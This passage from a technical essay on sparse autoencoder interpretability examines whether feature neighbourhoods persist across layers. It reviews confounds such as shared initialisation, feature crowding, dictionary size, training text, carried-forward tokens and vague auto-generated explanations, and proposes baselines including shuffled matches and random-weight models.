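A shared seed matters if features stay close to where they started. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) observed that decoder directions stayed close to their starting values in their own SAEs. To test how much the directions needed to move, they trained SAEs whose decoder directions each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values. On Gemma 2 2B, a JumpReLU SAE explained 79% of the variance with this restriction and 85% without it.

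Suppose the dictionaries for layers 10 and 11 start from the same vectors, and training moves each vector in an unrelated direction, leaving it with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its start. Feature 500 in layer 10 and feature 500 in layer 11 then have a cosine similarity of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, which many researchers would accept as a match. With 16,384 random starting directions and k = 10, the expected overlap between their neighbourhoods is about 2.5%, roughly 40 times the chance level. If training did not move the vectors at all, the overlap would be 100%, even though every neighbourhood would be a random collection of features.

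Gemma Scope's SAEs were trained on at least eight times as much text as those of Korznikov and colleagues, so their directions may have moved much further from their initial values. Many matched features in Gemma's later layers also had explanations that agreed, which a shared seed cannot cause. But a shared seed could lead two SAEs to divide a region in the same way when several ways are equally good, which would raise the match rate above what separate seeds would give.

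The public weights allow a simple test of whether the starting point still matters. If it does, a feature and its match in the next layer will have the same number far more often than once in 16,384 cases.

### Crowded regions are more reproducible

Some neighbourhoods depend on the seed less than others. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) asked whether one training run is enough to predict which features would reappear in another. They trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 features on layer 3 of Pythia-70m, using three seeds and up to a billion tokens. They called a feature stable if both other runs had a match with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, and unstable if neither did.

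Lim and colleagues measured crowding as a feature's average cosine similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Crowding alone predicted stability with an AUROC of 0.816, where 0.5 is guessing. Activation frequency gave only 0.610, and six statistics combined gave 0.869. Features in crowded regions were more stable. The researchers had expected the opposite, because a crowded region seems to leave an SAE more freedom to place its features.

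Crowding and stability both rely on cosine similarity, so a feature in a crowded region might find a match merely because there are many candidates nearby. Two checks count against this:

- **Rotating the other dictionary.** A random rotation preserves how crowded each region is but destroys the correspondence between the two dictionaries. Crowding then predicted the best matches no better than chance.
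- **Comparing activations.** The activations of a stable feature and its match had a median correlation of 0.90. The correlation with the second-best match was at most 0.03. Agreement was highest in the most crowded tenth of features, at 0.95, compared with 0.87 in the most isolated tenth.

The result is consistent with the finding that unstable features share a smaller set of dimensions. That set still has an effective size of 450 to 500 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, which leaves plenty of room for features to be far apart.

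Crowding creates a selection problem for research on neighbourhoods. The best-known examples, such as the features around the Golden Gate Bridge, come from regions with many closely related features. If such regions are also the most reproducible parts of a dictionary in larger models, persistence measured there will be higher than for a typical feature. A fair study would sample features at random, or report results separately for crowded and isolated features, each with its own two-seed baseline.

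Lim and colleagues tested whether features reappear but did not test whether they keep the same neighbours. All their runs also used the training text in the same order, which probably makes features easier to match. In GPT-2 small, crowding was still the best single predictor, but its AUROC was only 0.698.

The number of active features per token also had a large effect. With 64 active features, 64% of the dictionary was stable, and with 128, 56% was. With 256, only 3.4% was stable, or about 16% of the features that were ever active. Layers whose dictionaries differ in sparsity can therefore have very different ceilings.

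### Larger dictionaries have different neighbours

A larger dictionary can replace a smaller one's features as well as add to them. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compares eight dictionaries for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 features. Its stitching method adds a feature from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and measures the reconstruction error. If the error falls, the feature supplies information the smaller dictionary lacked. If the error rises, the smaller dictionary already covered the same content, which the reconstruction now includes twice, so the new feature has to replace an old one.

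Bussmann and Leask's earlier post, *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, gives figures for the two smallest dictionaries. Of the 1,536 features in the larger one, 657 had a cosine similarity of at most 0.7 to every feature in the smaller one. Adding these to the smaller dictionary one at a time reduced the error in 628 cases. One of them was active on the phrase "make sure". Its nearest features in the smaller dictionary concerned suggesting or reporting (0.35), certainty (0.30) and security (0.30). These three would appear in a list of its nearest neighbours only because the smaller dictionary contained nothing closer.

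Larger dictionaries can also combine features. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six features, one for each colour and one for each shape, and use two of them to represent a blue square. A larger one might have nine, one for each combination, and use only one for the blue square. The penalty on active features favours the second solution even though the combined features add no information.

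The two dictionaries have different neighbourhoods. If the six original directions are at right angles, none of them has a close neighbour. In the larger dictionary, blue square lies halfway between blue and square, so it has a cosine similarity of 0.5 to blue circle, blue triangle, red square and green square, and 0 to the rest. Both dictionaries describe the same states, so these four neighbours come from the way the SAE describes them.

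Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations in a real dictionary by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of a first. The second SAE approximated each of the 49,152 directions as a sum of about four components and explained 55% of their variance. A feature for Albert Einstein split into components for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. Its nearest neighbours could therefore be other physicists, other celebrities or other words beginning with E, depending on which components were strongest. A modest change in the components' strengths between two layers could reorder all of these neighbours.

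The dictionaries at both layers need to be the same size, but that may not be enough. One layer might have more to represent about food, leaving fewer features for shapes, so the two dictionaries could still describe shapes at different levels of detail. Repeating the comparison with a second dictionary size, as Gemma Scope and Llama Scope allow, would help to detect this. A neighbourhood that persists at both sizes is less likely to result from the choice of size.

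### The training text

The text used to train an SAE may matter even more than the seed. An informal experiment posted on an online forum compared dictionaries of 12,288 features trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, matching features by decoder direction. Dictionaries trained on the same web text with different seeds had matches for 55% of features. With the same seed but different text, the figure was 29% between two broad text collections and 15% between ordinary web text and a set of simple children's stories. The dictionaries still reconstructed states from each other's texts reasonably well, so quite different sets of features can represent the same states.

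The dictionaries in a public collection are normally all trained on the same text, so differences in text don't reduce the match rate between layers. But the shared text alone could make the neighbourhoods at two layers similar. To test for this, a researcher could train the dictionaries for two layers on different corpora, then compare their match rate with that of two dictionaries for a single layer trained on those same corpora.

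### Words that travel through the model

Closeness can also persist because the residual stream carries the current word forward. In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) compared a model's state at the end of each of 38,000 prompts with its states for single tokens presented without context. At every layer of every model they tested, some single-token state was very similar to the prompt's state, and the state for the prompt's last token was often among the closest. A component shared by all states may account for part of the high similarity, but it would not explain why the last token's state ranks so high.

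SAEs use much of their capacity to reconstruct common single tokens, because these tokens dominate the training text and reconstructing them well reduces the error most. Dooms and Wilhelm estimate that 35–45% of features in Joseph Bloom's GPT-2 small dictionaries mainly reconstruct such tokens. At layer 8, two thirds of the way through the model, 76% of features were active on at least one token presented alone.

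Suppose the model's input vectors for the tokens "tea" and "coffee" are close because the words occur in similar sentences. The residual stream carries both vectors through every layer. The SAE at each layer learns one feature for each token, with about the same angle between them, so the two features remain neighbours. This would happen even if no layer used the fact that both are drinks. The same mechanism would preserve closeness due to spelling or capital letters, which may be the only link between Fox News and wolf.

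The method proposed by Dooms and Wilhelm could serve as a control. They add a table to the SAE with one learned vector for each token $t$ in the vocabulary:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\mathrm{dec}} + W_{\mathrm{lookup}}(t).$$

The table supplies the part of the state that depends only on the current token, and the features account for the rest. In these SAEs, fewer than 5% of features were active on any single token presented alone. In a small blind test with 20 features per SAE, average feature complexity in a TopK SAE rose from 1.7 to 3.0 on a scale from 1 (single tokens) to 5 (deep meaning).

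Training such SAEs at every layer and measuring neighbourhood overlap would show how much of the closeness remains without the word itself. An approach that needs less compute is to keep only features that are active on many different tokens. Later layers should have enough of them, since Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found that features of trained Pythia models responded to a wider range of tokens in deeper layers. Carried-forward words should therefore explain less of the closeness in later layers than in early ones.

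### Explanations that fit too many features

Any claim that neighbours have related meanings also depends on how accurately the features are explained. In the usual test, a language model uses a feature's explanation to pick out the passages that activate it. Paulo and Belrose obtained an average score of 0.72 for their 32,768-feature SAEs, with a quarter of explanations scoring below 0.62. Korznikov and colleagues, using a different explainer, obtained 0.90 for features in Gemma 2 2B. Half of the test passages activated the feature in both cases, so guessing would score about 0.5.

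These scores are weak evidence of whether an explanation distinguishes a feature from others. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 features from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-70m that human experts had labelled. The experts used only 235 different labels, and 82% of the features shared a label with at least one other feature. The label "plural nouns" covered 101 features from 18 places in the two models. According to the experts' notes, some of these features were active in algebra and others in scientific text or code, so they were not interchangeable.

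Shared labels are a particular problem for comparisons between layers. Of the 106 labels that the experts used more than once, 60 appeared at two or more layers. A method that compares descriptions would find the same meaning at each of those layers, even if the features had nothing else in common.

Two unrelated features can pass the usual tests. In an invented example, one feature is active on chemical names in patents and is explained as "technical terms", while the other is active on function names in computer code and is explained as "technical terms and names". To score the first explanation, a language model is given 50 passages that activate the feature and 50 random ones. It classifies all 50 patent passages as technical, but also 10 of the random passages, which are technical too, so the explanation scores (50 + 40)/100 = 0.90. The second explanation could score just as well, and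 a comparison of the two explanations would rate the features as nearly identical.

When 50 pieces of code that activate the second feature replace the random passages, the model accepts all 100 passages and the score falls to 0.50. With the explanation "chemical names in patents", the model would reject the code and the score would stay high.

Some researchers have started to address vague feature descriptions. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) instructs its judge to be cautious about explanations such as "things", "terms" and "context words". McCann proposes a score based on passages that activate one of two similar features but not the other. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) includes a test of this kind, using passages that activate a feature with a similar decoder direction but not the feature being tested. This level of difficulty is right for neighbourhoods, because a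 description that cannot separate a feature from its neighbours automatically makes them look related.

### Shuffled matches and random models

Even a specific explanation with a high score does not prove that a feature reflects something the model has learned. Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models after replacing the trained weights with random ones. In many settings, especially with larger models, the explanations scored about as well as those for the trained models. Korznikov and colleagues found much the same in their restricted SAEs. When a BatchTopK SAE's directions had to stay near random starting values, explanations scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 for ordinary training.

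Stability across seeds distinguishes trained models from random ones much better than explanation scores do. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights and found that the share of stable features collapsed, although many explanations still scored highly. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) points out that stability alone is not evidence of meaning. For example, a feature for the letters "Tor" could reappear in every run.

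Two further baselines would make neighbourhood overlap easier to interpret. The first shuffles the matches to give the overlap expected from hubs and chance. The second repeats the whole procedure on a model with random weights. One variant used by Heap and colleagues suits this well because it keeps the trained token vectors and randomises everything else. Words that were close at the input can stay close in this copy, even though its layers are untrained. Lan and colleagues used both random pairs and a copy of this kind, though for whole arrangements of features rather than neighbourhood overlap.

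The random copy needs its own two-seed baseline, since its dictionaries are less reproducible. Suppose a study produced these overlaps:

| Comparison | Real model | Copy with random layers |
|---|---|---|
| Layers 10 and 11 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Layer 10, two seeds | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Layers 10 and 11, shuffled matches | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The overlap between layers is 0.30 in the real model and 0.12 in the copy, both well above the shuffled level. But the real model reaches 75% of its own ceiling, while the copy reaches 80% of its own. In this example, the trained layers preserve neighbourhoods no better than random ones do, and the real model's overlap is higher because its dictionaries are more reproducible.
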